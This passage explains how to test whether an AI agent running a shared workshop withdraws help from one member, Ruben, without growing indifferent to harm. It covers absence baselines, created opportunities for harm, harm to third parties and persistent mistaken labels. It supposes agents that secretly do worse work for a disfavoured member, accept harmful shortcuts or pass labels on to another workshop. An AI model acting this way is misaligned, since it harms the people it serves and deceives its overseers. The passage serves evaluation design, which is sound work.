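Scrambling the designs leaves Ruben 0.3 points below the absent run, so the test detects it. If his weekly points have a standard deviation of 1, the tester would need about 200 weeks of each run to be confident of a difference that size, which would bring the standard error of the difference to 0.1.

That version passes even though the fumes take 0.4 points a week from him. After withdrawing help, the agent still gives him warnings worth 0.5 points, which outweigh the loss in his score. He wouldn't get those warnings if the agent were absent, so the pass mark should be the absent score plus the value of the floor, or 1.0. The tester should also list each injury separately.

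The test can also classify a harmless withdrawal as harmful. If the tester deletes the agent, its repair bookings disappear and Ruben can take those hours. He might then score 3 in the absent run, and an agent that was only keeping its own slots would seem to take 2 points from him. To avoid this, the tester should leave the repair bookings in place and remove only the agent's dealings with members. Krakovna and colleagues mention an earlier proposal to define doing nothing as switching the agent off, and point out that switching off is hard to represent in environments that have no action for it.

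The result also depends on when the agent's absence begins. If the agent deletes its copies of Ruben's designs without notice, he is worse off than if he had never had the agent and had kept his own copies, but perhaps no worse off than if someone had switched the agent off that morning. As with the two inaction baselines, the tester should run both versions and investigate the larger loss.

The absence test misses harm already under way when the comparison starts, as with the open door in Krakovna and colleagues' example, and losses that a second system would have caused anyway. Beckers and colleagues' definition is more useful for those losses, because the tester can hold fixed the fact that the second system never acted.

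Rare harms are the hardest to find by waiting for them to happen. Suppose that once every 200 weeks, on average, an indifferent agent could save time by injuring Ruben. There is a 95% chance that no such opportunity will arise during a ten-week trial, and if none does, the agent will look just like one that has only withdrawn help.

The tester therefore has to create the opportunities, for example by offering the agent a shortcut that would do 4 points of damage to a member and varying how many points the shortcut saves. If the member's harm weight is 1, the agent should refuse any saving below 4 points. If the agent refuses anything below 4 when the shortcut would harm Ana but accepts a saving of 1 when it would harm Ruben, Ruben's harm weight has fallen to a quarter of Ana's or less.

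### Signs that the rule has gone wrong

That difference is the clearest sign of withdrawal turning into indifference. It can develop without anyone changing the harm weight, for example if a programmer turns off the cutter's safety camera along with Ruben's other services. The workshop's records would then show near misses becoming more common during Ruben's bookings than during other people's.

Third parties can lose protection at the same time. In the table, Ana's score falls from 2.8 to 2.4 when the agent vents fumes at Ruben, because she shares the room with him. She still does better than she did under the considerate agent, so comparing only the considerate run with the venting run would hide the harm to her. In a real workshop, testers can compare members who share Ruben's hours with members who don't.

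An agent may also pretend to help while doing the job badly. To detect this, a tester can submit the same 200 files with known fire risks under two names. If the agent flags 95% of them for Ana and 75% for Ruben, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The safety checks on the floor should be equally good for both. If the agent has withdrawn a service, such as advice on cleaner cuts, it should tell Ruben so instead of giving him worse advice.

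Mistaken labels can persist after the workshop has corrected them. Deleting the original entry may leave copies behind, because the agent may have written "Ana is a defector" in its notes or passed it to another workshop. To check for this, a tester can label a simulated member, clear the label and compare how the agent treats her with how it treats an identical member who was never labeled. Withdrawals with no end date and repeated appeals with the same cause also suggest that mistaken labels are persisting.

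Acting on a label can even produce evidence that seems to confirm it. If the agent bars Ana from booking because of her missing releases, she will have no slots to release, and her record will look just as bad the following week even if she is willing to cooperate. The agent has to let her book enough slots to show that she will give some up.
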